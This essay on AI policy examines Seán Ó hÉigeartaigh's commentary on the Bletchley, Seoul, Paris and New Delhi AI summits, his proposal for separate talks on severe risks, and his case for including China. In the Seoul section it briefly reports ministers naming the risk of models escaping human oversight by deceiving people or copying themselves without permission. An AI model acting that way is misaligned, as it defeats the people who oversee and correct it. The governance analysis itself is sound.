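# Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the AI Safety Summits and International AI Governance

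## Who Ó hÉigeartaigh is and what the three summits did

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is a researcher at the University of Cambridge who studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and how governments might manage them. Since November 2023 he has commented on a series of international AI summits, which the British government began at Bletchley Park and which continued in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. The United States, China and the European Union agreed at Bletchley on a common text about the dangers of the most advanced AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

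The Bletchley summit focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown quote the official British definition in *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*. That definition is tied to the best models of the day, so models that were at the frontier in 2023 no longer come close to qualifying.

Several companies at that frontier say their goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, describe AGI as the theoretical point at which AI matches or outperforms people on most cognitive tasks. They add that the usual formulation includes the claim that whoever gets there first gains a crucial strategic advantage. Arguments about China rely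 heavily on that claim.

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain set up the first. Some governments have since replaced "safety" in the name with "security" or another word.

### His posts and advisory roles

Ó hÉigeartaigh directs the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme (AI:FAR), which two Cambridge centres run jointly. One is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies global risks from new technologies and human activity. The other is the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where he is a professor. He came to the subject from biology. The profile *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, lists a doctorate in genome evolution from Trinity College Dublin.

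He has spent much of his career building research centres. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he managed an Oxford programme on the impacts of future technology from 2011 to 2014 and then helped to develop the Leverhulme Centre itself. In between, he was founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which he and its founders set up between 2013 and 2015. He led its major research projects until 2020 and was its acting director from 2021 to 2023. By the time of the Bletchley summit, he had worked on the long-term effects of AI for about twelve years.

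Ó hÉigeartaigh says he serves on an AI working group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, and on an international working group of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body. The OECD's profile page, *Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh*, lists his OECD group as the Expert Group on AI Futures. He also says he has served on the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, and on the Partnership on AI, a non-profit of companies, academics and campaigners, and that he regularly advises the United Nations and national governments. According to the Centre for Science and Policy, he has also briefed the British government up to ministerial level.

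Ó hÉigeartaigh has complained that the same few exhausted academics and civil society people take part in all of these bodies, fitting the work around teaching and fundraising, while the big companies pay staff to sit on standards committees full time.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-chairs the International AI Governance Programme of the World AI Conference, a large annual event in Shanghai, and leads projects that build cooperation on AI governance with researchers in China. These roles are relevant to weighing his views on China because they give him better access to Chinese experts than most Western commentators have, as well as a professional stake in that cooperation continuing.

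### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the summit aimed to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. On the first day, the countries present agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The government told the UK Parliament that 28 governments had signed it. The European Union also signed.

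Every state in attendance signed, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*, so the official attendance list, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), is a fair guide to the signatories. It includes 27 governments besides Britain's, among them the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. From China, it also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent.

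The signatories recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" in frontier models and said that the developers of those models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for their safety. They also mentioned human rights, fairness, bias and privacy. Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London who has criticised the attention paid to existential risk, wrote on social media that he was pleasantly surprised by the breadth of the text. Other critics objected to the guest list. One invited campaigner asked why, if this was a global conversation, most of the civil society groups attending came from the United States and Britain.

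The Declaration stated shared concern but set no binding rules. Two other results of the Bletchley summit had longer-lasting practical effects. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the UK's AI Safety Institute, which grew out of an existing government taskforce. He later called it "the first of its kind" (China Daily, 2024). The governments also commissioned an expert panel, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to assess the evidence on the risks of advanced AI. Its work became the International AI Safety Report.

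Ó hÉigeartaigh's documented work on the summit took place outside its meetings. Just before it began, he helped write a rapid review of the safety policies of six leading AI companies. He published a short reaction, *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), on the opening day, and a longer essay for the University of Cambridge, *The AI Summit was a promising start* (2023), a week later.

It is unclear whether he was at Bletchley Park in person. The government's list names organisations, not people, and its 46 academic and civil society bodies include Oxford, Birmingham and Liverpool John Moores but not Cambridge. The Global Partnership on AI and the Partnership on AI are both listed, so he could in principle have gone with one of them, but he doesn't say that he did in either his comment or his essay. When an opposition MP asked in January 2024 for the names of the people who had attended,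 the minister replied in UK Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024) that a more detailed list was still to come.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was a lighter event than Bletchley. Leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met in person on the second (Yang, 2024, *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*).

The two days of the Seoul summit had different signatories, and accounts often confuse them. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces all three government texts. The leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration. They also agreed an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent,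 in which they set out an ambition to build "an international network among key partners" for the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes originated in this statement.

On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed a longer statement that covered extreme risks in considerable detail. The ministers named two kinds of severe risk: models that could meaningfully help non-state groups to get or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They undertook to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the levels at which such risks would count as severe if nothing were done to reduce them. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

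Sixteen AI companies made their own promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the companies promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect the trained models against theft and, before the Paris summit, publish frameworks for handling severe risks. By a civil society tracker's count, six companies had fully met the commitments when the deadline passed in February 2025, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

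The Asia Business Daily lists China among the countries at the ministers' session in Seoul, but China signed none of the three texts. The ministers' signatures omit China, Brazil and Ireland, which had attended Bletchley, and add Chile and Mexico, which had not. China Daily reported at the time that there was Chinese participation among the sixteen companies, so part of Chinese industry made the same promises as its American rivals. The network of institutes formed with no Chinese member.

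Ó hÉigeartaigh discusses the Seoul summit in a couple of sentences of *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), an essay for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank. He credits Seoul with carrying Bletchley's aims forward. No comment by him from the time of the summit has turned up, nor any evidence that he attended.

### Paris, February 2025

France held the third summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The hosts dropped "Safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. It was far larger than the first two. techUK, the British technology trade body, counted nearly a hundred countries and more than a thousand participants from companies and civil society during a week of events. The agenda was also broader. Akin's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* (2025) lists five main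 themes, beginning with public interest AI, which meant building open public infrastructure for the AI sector.

In his RUSI essay, Ó hÉigeartaigh presents this as an unexpected turn after Seoul, but the Seoul texts suggest attentive readers had some warning. The leaders there already referred to the next meeting by its new name, and they described safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals without ranking them. It was harder to foresee how far the French hosts would take the change.

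The summit closed with a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) lists 60 "actors" as signatories, while *Expert Comment* (Tasioulas, Cofone and Green) lists 57 states plus bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the European Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, several other countries from the Bletchley process also declined.

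The biggest announcements in Paris were about money. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion investment fund for Europe. The full International AI Safety Report, which the governments had commissioned at Bletchley, had also just been published, but it received little attention.

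A new Chinese organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), also took part in the summit's side events. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* noted that the official list of side events described it as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". CnAISDA hosted its own official side event on 11 February, which the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University (2025) helped to organise. China now had a body that could talk to the other AI safety institutes, although it remained outside their network.

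Ó hÉigeartaigh never says in his essay on Paris that he attended the summit, but the essay reads as if he did. He includes himself among those who had underestimated how fast politics was changing, and he describes safety presentations in hotels around the city, a back room for the scientific report, and what people were talking about on the first morning. He could have learned these details from colleagues.

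The next summit after Paris took place in New Delhi in February 2026. A group called AI Safety Connect held a meeting there on the gap between the speed of AI deployment and the state of safety measures, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

### His texts on the summits and on China

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the first two of these texts in the days around Bletchley. He wrote the RUSI essay, which covers all three summits, after Paris, so its account of Bletchley's purpose has the benefit of hindsight.

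- 1 November 2023: in the *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* he welcomes the consensus and asks for concrete governance steps to follow.
- 8 November 2023: in *The AI Summit was a promising start* he argues that voluntary self-regulation by AI companies is not enough.
- 2025: in the RUSI essay he proposes separate talks for the severe risks, away from the general summits.
- 2025: in The Wire China he and Loke argue that American companies are racing towards AGI and that China is not.
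- 2026: in a paper with Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and a fourth co-author, who previewed it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he traces how the American technology industry has used the idea of a race with China to get the policies it wants.

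## From "safety" to "action": what he thinks the summits are for

### What he asked for in 2023

Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the Bletchley Declaration as a beginning. He wrote on the summit's opening day that the test would be cooperation on "the concrete governance steps that need to follow". None of the six companies he had helped to review met every standard that the British government had just set out, and a week later, in his essay for the University of Cambridge, he concluded that "we cannot rely on voluntary self-regulation". He wanted national regulators who could step in at each stage of a model's development, as they do with new medicines, and international regulators working alongside them.

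Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped governments would use the later summits in South Korea and France to build a consensus on international regulation and decide which standards every country must share and which each could set for itself. He gave no examples of either kind of standard.

His first condition was that the Global South be represented from then on. Most of the world had been absent from Bletchley, and he did not want AI to become the business of "a club of wealthy countries" while everyone else lived with the results. His second was that the extreme risks of frontier AI must not distract from the harms AI was already doing, such as entrenching bias or spreading misinformation during elections.

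### Bletchley in hindsight

In his RUSI essay, written after the Paris summit, he describes Bletchley's purpose more narrowly and ascribes three aims to the series. The first was to strengthen the science of frontier risk, which governments did by commissioning the International AI Safety Report. The second was to give leading companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks. The third was to build towards cooperation on risks that cross borders and geopolitical divides. He credits Seoul with an interim version of the report and with frameworks from a wider set of companies.

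International regulation, which he had asked for in 2023, isn't on this list. The organisers talked about regulation too. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, quotes Rishi Sunak in June 2023 saying he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". So the omission would still need explaining even if he was describing the organisers' aims and not his own wishes.

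Ó hÉigeartaigh also says in the essay that Bletchley was unique in taking seriously, "at least implicitly", the idea that the companies might succeed in building AGI. This emphasis came later, as neither of his 2023 texts uses the term "AGI". But it fits the events of 2023, when, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Sunak, discussed the severity of existential risk with him and argued that Britain could lead an international summit.

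He defends the summit's narrow focus by arguing that the United Nations, the OECD, the G20 and others were already working on the wider social questions. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a policy memo by thirty authors from Western and Chinese institutions, made the same case shortly before the Paris summit. It points out that no other forum deals specifically with the most capable systems.

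### His account of Paris

Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the organisers of the Paris summit removed discussion of risk altogether. Participants hastily arranged their own sessions in hotels around the city to discuss security threats and company safety frameworks. The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Vice President JD Vance then told them that he had not come to talk about AI safety, attacked burdensome regulation and offered the United States as the partner of choice.

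Other people who were worried about AI risk give much the same account. Transformer attributes the "science fiction" remark to Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet recall banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and say the programme left out any follow-up from the companies that had promised safety frameworks in Seoul. Better evidence comes from MacCarthy, who was delighted with the result but agrees in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025) that the conference "largely ignored these far-fetched risks".

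Ó hÉigeartaigh's word "excised" still goes a little too far. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on institutions for frontier AI, reports that one of the five official workstreams covered trust, safety and security. In the final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), governments commend Bletchley and Seoul and note the voluntary commitments made there. But they say nothing about the thresholds for severe risk that ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready by then. Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint that the text made only a cursory allusion to Bletchley's aims is fair.

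He describes a leaked draft of that statement as the talk of the first morning, and says that hope of consensus was gone by the second day. But the text was largely settled before anyone arrived, and what remained open was mainly who would sign. Transformer had published the draft the week before and later found the final version identical. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all EU member governments had voted for endorsement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the Paris summit opened.

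Ó hÉigeartaigh also repeats a report in the Times that the United States had stipulated that the statement should not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text doesn't mention existential risk, but it cites UN resolutions and has a passage on energy and the environment, so if the United States did make these demands, it got only the first. Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate reason for not signing. Ó hÉigeartaigh speculates that the administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusivity.

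He is right that the United States and Britain refused to sign. His claim that multiple other countries from the Bletchley process "had refused to sign" is less certain. Wildeford (2025), in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, names Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines as Bletchley signatories missing from the Paris statement, and the Canadian list supports this. But a missing name could mean a refusal, a delay or a lack of interest. The list may also have grown, since the Canadian version has 60 names and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64.

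Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the change happened because governments wanted to show their commitment to accelerating AI and to adjust to the result of the American election. The safety community had expected the hosts to respect the process begun at Bletchley even if their priorities changed. "They were wrong," he writes, and he counts himself among those who underestimated the speed and scale of the political shift. This matters for his 2023 plan, which had depended on governments keeping up their momentum. Wildeford instead thought the mood that week had overcorrected and would change again by 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh allowed that a major security incident might shift the mood, but he planned for a world in which it stayed the same.

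### The separate safety track

He thought the work urgent because of what the heads of the leading companies were forecasting in early 2025. The New York Times had reported that OpenAI's chief executive told the American president to expect AGI within his term. Google DeepMind's chief executive gave a 50% chance of AI with Einstein-level intellectual ability by 2030. Anthropic's chief executive expected systems better than all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks as early as 2026 and "almost certainly" by 2030, although Transformer gave his early date as 2027. All three had a commercial interest in being believed. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that it would be reckless to ignore the possibility that they will do what they say, though he doesn't treat their claims as a proven roadmap. He also notes that some formerly dismissive experts were becoming less sceptical as models passed harder tests.

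The next summit was to be in India, and he advised people concerned about extreme risks against trying to restore Bletchley's goals there, or to find a formula that put extreme risk beside economic acceleration, inclusion and present harms. He expected that the issues would overlap in confusing ways, the communities committed to each would fall out, and the outputs would at best be too watered down to bring real progress on any of them. He thought severe risks should instead have "their own dedicated processes", with technical and security experts closely involved.

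Any realistic international cooperation needs the United States, and Vance had just made clear that the administration opposed broad regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the Americans to accept talks more easily if they were confined to the most advanced models, because such talks would place few demands on the rest of the economy. He suggested that Britain and the United States start by testing frontier models together and then bring in allies, while countries on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, helped the two sides find common ground. The rival powers could begin by cooperating against attacks by criminals and other non-state groups, which threaten all of them.

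Velasco and colleagues had already proposed something similar, but within the summits. In their plan, a core group of states would negotiate on advanced AI, with the leading companies probably attending as observers. The host would run a second, wider track on public benefits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says that the summits already had two levels, with a large group that included China and a smaller group of American allies.

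Keeping the safety talks inside the summit retains the heads of state, whose presence Velasco and colleagues credit with pushing companies to take safety seriously, and the regular deadline, which they also value. Talks among specialists would have neither unless governments supplied them. But the memo leaves hosts with final authority over what their summit delivers, and an unsympathetic host was the problem in Paris. Ó hÉigeartaigh's version removes that weakness, though it is much less detailed. Velasco and colleagues cover hosting, staffing, membership criteria and interim meetings, whereas he doesn't say who would convene his talks, how often they would meet or who would qualify to attend.

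### The "club of wealthy countries"

Who attends is an awkward question for him, given what he wrote in 2023. His 2025 essay refers to "AI-leading nations" and doesn't mention representation for the Global South. Velasco and colleagues listed fifteen countries and the European Union as possible core members of their own version, which gives an idea of how such a group might look. The list includes China, India and the United Arab Emirates, but no country from Africa or Latin America. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made the objection in Delhi a year later, saying that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries", according to UN India's *UN chief concludes four-day India visit after AI Impact Summit address* (2026).

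His two positions conflict less than they seem to. In 2023 he asked governments to separate the standards that must be international from those that need not be, and a track for severe risks is one way to do that. Bias, jobs and access to the technology would stay with the general summits and the UN, where their advocates would no longer have to compete with discussion of catastrophe. This might protect attention to present harms better than one crowded summit could.

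His retreat on regulation is also smaller than it looks. In 2025 he recommends the separate track partly because it needs no "broad and potentially burdensome regulatory interventions across society". That does not rule out licensing AI like a medicine, because strict rules for a few frontier developers would not be broad in that sense. He no longer calls for international regulation as such, and writes instead of shared best practices, agreed red lines and perhaps, eventually, global standards.

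His proposal leaves the problem of representation unresolved. By his own account the severe risks cross borders, so people in the excluded countries would bear the consequences of whatever the small group decided or failed to decide. A larger body could review the group's work, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance is now a candidate. Its first meeting, in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). His essay doesn't provide for a link of this kind. He seems to have given up breadth for a better chance of American participation, and he half concedes this when he writes that a narrower focus should make US support easier to get "for better or worse".

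### Those who welcomed the Paris agenda

In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the Paris summit's move away from Bletchley's focus on existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work. They argue that most of what matters about AI is not a question of safety. In their view, whether AI helps workers or replaces them depends on competition law, incentives for tools that make people more productive, and unions with a say in how employers use AI. They also take seriously Vance's point that the big companies calling for safety rules stand to gain if those rules keep out new competitors. Wildeford disputes this point, saying that the large technology companies mostly lobby against regulation.

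Ó hÉigeartaigh could accept most of this, since his plan would leave the general summits free for these subjects. The Oxford piece also called Paris a missed opportunity, because the leading democracies failed to agree on a cooperative approach to regulation. Pushing existential risk aside had not been enough to produce that agreement.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, challenges him more directly. He divides the dangers of advanced AI into real and speculative ones. The real ones are disinformation, new kinds of cyberattack, and help for amateurs who want to make chemical or biological weapons. He says these arise in the models themselves and need to be managed there, and he wants government institutes to test for all of them. The speculative one is AI escaping human control. He thinks the phrase "AI safety" made this danger seem more credible by grouping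 it with the others, and made sober testing bodies look preoccupied with doom. MacCarthy is wrong that the Seoul summit dealt almost exclusively with safety, because the leaders there put innovation and inclusivity alongside it.

The two men want much of the same work done. Ó hÉigeartaigh's track also concentrates on security, and he lists cyberattacks and bioweapons among the risks that the Bletchley summit recognised. They disagree about loss of control, which MacCarthy would drop from the agenda. Ó hÉigeartaigh ends his essay with it, quoting the British technology secretary's view that losing control of AGI "would be catastrophic". If that danger is as remote as MacCarthy believes, the separate track could be an ordinary security arrangement and would be much less urgent. But the agenda he prefers would omit the risk that most needs advance agreement if the companies' forecasts are even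 roughly right.

Campos and Touzet share Ó hÉigeartaigh's alarm about Paris but doubt that safety is best pursued alone. They would first try the two tracks of the Oxford memo. If that failed, they would follow the example of the early nuclear conferences, above all the one in Geneva in 1955, where governments sent technical experts to share knowledge about civilian nuclear power. The prospect of benefits persuaded them to attend, the discussion drew attention to safety, and the conference led to a lasting international forum during the Cold War. This is a good reply to the claim that mixing agendas yields weak results. A government with no frontier AI company has little reason to attend a meeting only about other countries' dangerous models, but more if it can also learn how to use AI there.

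However, the example doesn't quite show that a general summit can combine benefits with safety. The 1955 meeting did so among specialists in one technical field, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh was objecting to a political gathering that tries to cover extreme risk, investment, inclusion and social harm together. The two cases also differ in who holds the knowledge, since private companies build frontier AI and a conference of government scientists would need them to share what they know.

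### New Delhi, February 2026

The India summit gave some indication of whether his advice was sound. The Future of Life Institute (2026), the group behind a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, did roughly what he had warned against. It sent the organisers safety and governance recommendations arranged under the hosts' themes of people, planet and progress. Under "people", for example, it proposed helping countries audit the AI systems used within their borders.

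Very little about severe risk reached the official texts. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) has one short part on "Secure and Trusted AI", in which the endorsing governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and mention a voluntary collection of tools and best practices. The declaration does not use the words "frontier" or "catastrophic", or mention Bletchley, which even the Paris signatories had commended. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two voluntary commitments that companies made, to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures. Both may be useful, but neither deals with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

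The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, said that people in the corridors had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had made it into the official outcome. Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted watered-down outputs, and the safety advocates got them, but this is weak confirmation. India had its own priorities and might have produced the same text whatever anyone recommended, and there was no separate track in Delhi to compare it with.

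The summit included two speakers whom a closed meeting of AI-leading states might not have invited, which counts against his view. Digital Watch reports that, at a session on international safety coordination, the Malaysian politician Gobind Singh Deo argued that regulations are not put into practice unless dedicated agencies enforce them. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank asked for help in building safety into developing countries' systems before large-scale deployment.

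The other is that the United States endorsed the Delhi declaration, as did Britain and China, although it covers seven broad themes, from energy to job training. Its breadth evidently did not deter Washington. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, used his speech in Delhi to reject centralised oversight of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) infers that Washington may support voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal global governance. If so, a narrow agenda will not be enough to win American support for obligations such as the red lines that Ó hÉigeartaigh wants.

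He has made no known assessment of the declaration. Nolan quotes only one remark from him, about Greenland, which President Trump had been trying to acquire. He said that many of his American colleagues did not grasp how much this had changed things for the EU and other countries, and seemed to be "still reading from last year's notes". The remark is relevant to his own proposal, though he didn't draw the connection. He had wanted the separate track to start with British and American cooperation and then expand to a circle of allies, and those allies now trusted the United States less.

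Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host one in 2028, according to Swissinfo. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced in July 2026 that the Geneva meeting will take place on 21 and 22 June, La Télé reported. The Swiss government, the Federal Council (2026), has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will be in charge of carrying them out. Campos and Touzet had something close to this in mind, with a scientist running a meeting in Geneva that covers both benefits and safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against this kind of mixture, and the plans announced in August 2026 cover the safe use of AI but not how companies develop frontier models.

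## Why he wants China included

Ó hÉigeartaigh's proposal for handling severe risks works only if China eventually joins, and he has wanted China included in international talks since the Bletchley summit. In his 2023 essay for the University of Cambridge, he called Chinese participation "crucial". He expected AI to advance rapidly in China, where it is a strategic priority. He also rated China's rules on generative AI among the most robust in the world.

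Those rules are weaker evidence than he suggested, because they showed that Beijing would constrain its AI companies but not that it feared the dangers discussed at Bletchley. He and Kristy Loke acknowledge in their 2025 article for The Wire China that Chinese models often come with censorship of sensitive political topics. A government can censor what chatbots say about politics without having any rule on models that help people make weapons. In a 2026 interview with ISDP, a Stockholm think tank, Tom Abram saw room for Europe and China to agree on technical safety and the labelling of AI content, but deeper disagreement about the authority of the state.

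### The order he proposed in 2025

By the time of the RUSI essay, his plan brought China in later, after Britain, the United States and their allies. He suggested that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States then chaired, might help bring in the allies. He also suggested Singapore, which had done similar work on cybersecurity, as a go-between with China, but warned that this role might now be harder.

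He would start talks with China on the threat from criminals and other non-state groups, because the big powers' interests coincide there. China, the United States and Britain each have far more computer systems to protect than any gang. None of them gains if outsiders take over a powerful model and use it to disrupt critical infrastructure or commit large-scale fraud. Governments that had worked together on this might go on to share methods for making models hard to attack. He thought global standards could start this way, even while the technological competition continued.

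The plan is hard to reconcile with his 2023 statement that it was "essential that China is part of any international effort" to manage AI. Taken literally, that rules out starting with Britain, the United States and their allies. He could answer that China can join the talks later and still be part of the effort. He also never says that China must wait until the allies have finished, so the go-betweens could start work at once.

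His recommendation of the network in the RUSI essay is harder to defend, because the network has no Chinese member and he does not object to that. Later the same year, he and Loke wrote in The Wire China that excluding Chinese institutions had weakened the prospects for international cooperation. If the allies agree on testing methods first, China will be asked to accept standards that other countries wrote. His aim has stayed the same since 2023, but he has not settled on how to achieve it.

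He and Loke also blame the American decision to put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, on the Entity List, which restricts trade with listed organisations. They also cite American experts who think export controls on advanced chips have made it harder to work with China on AI governance.

### How the race narrative gets in the way

The obstacle he has written about most is the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are in a contest for AI supremacy that the United States must win. He accepts that the two countries are rivals but disputes that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to turn it into lasting dominance. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he calls that story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a line quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple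 Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a longer passage, apparently from the same paper, in which he argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies.

He argues that the narrative of a race between the US and China to reach AGI damages diplomacy in several ways. If the first country to reach AGI gains a permanent advantage, a government that slows down or shares its safety methods could lose everything, so no agreement looks worth the risk. American companies also use the fear of China to lobby against regulation at home, which leaves Washington with fewer rules of its own to bring to a negotiation. The narrative could also come true, because Chinese leaders who often hear that America is racing them may decide that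 they have to race too.

*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, looks at where the story came from and who has used it. Liu drew on it for much of the Transformer article, which follows the story from 2017 through congressional testimony, company submissions, advertising, government appointments and political donations. One episode bears directly on trust between the two countries. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

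The Transformer article also shows people using the same story to defend opposite policies. Officials under President Biden used it to justify cutting off China's access to advanced chips, and under President Trump it became a reason to sell American technology as widely as possible. A story that can support either policy probably isn't based on a careful reading of what China is doing.

The evidence that the story has hurt cooperation is thinner. Rendall and colleagues cite the paper for the claims that a race would make joint safety research much harder and encourage secrecy, but these are arguments about what a race would do. Liu's best example, from Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, is telling but rests on one remark at one meeting. Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global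 dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

A claim can be true even if the people promoting it profit from it, and Liu grants that some of them have legitimate concerns. But people outside Ó hÉigeartaigh's circle have reached similar conclusions to his. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo argues that the aggressive American approach to China risks a conflict and upends progress towards a global safety framework.

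### The case for keeping China out

Liz Truss, the former British prime minister, wrote to Rishi Sunak before the Bletchley summit and urged him to reconsider China's invitation. She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead of "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". Sunak replied that any serious AI strategy had to include an attempt to engage all the leading AI powers.

A good deal of official British policy supported Truss's position. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), which favoured a cautious invitation, lists the reasons for worry. The government had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge". It had barred the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G network, and had said in its cyber strategy that China's technical development would probably be the biggest single influence on British cybersecurity in the years ahead.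 Britain and its allies had also blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system.

The last item is a serious problem for Ó hÉigeartaigh, because he wants cooperation to start with defending against cyberattacks by non-state groups. That assumes governments can tell such groups apart from states, and that China wants to stop them. If Western governments are right about the Exchange attack, China would be helping to defend against hackers while backing some of its own. He could reply that rivals often cooperate against third parties while spying on each other, but the plan would still need a way to handle attacks whose origin is disputed.

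Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a more developed alternative, an "entente strategy", in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. As Transformer summarises it, a group of allied countries would build up their AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to the key chips. Once ahead, they would offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Those that refused would face a superior, AI-equipped military. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), Amodei and Altman both think a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first.

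This argument is stronger than the objection to keeping bad company. If advanced AI could make a dictatorship permanent, it matters a great deal who controls it, and even Rendall and colleagues call that fear reasonable. A lead might also help with safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leading country could use part of its advantage to make its systems safe. It could then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. On this view, Ó hÉigeartaigh's approach would give up bargaining power before negotiations begin.

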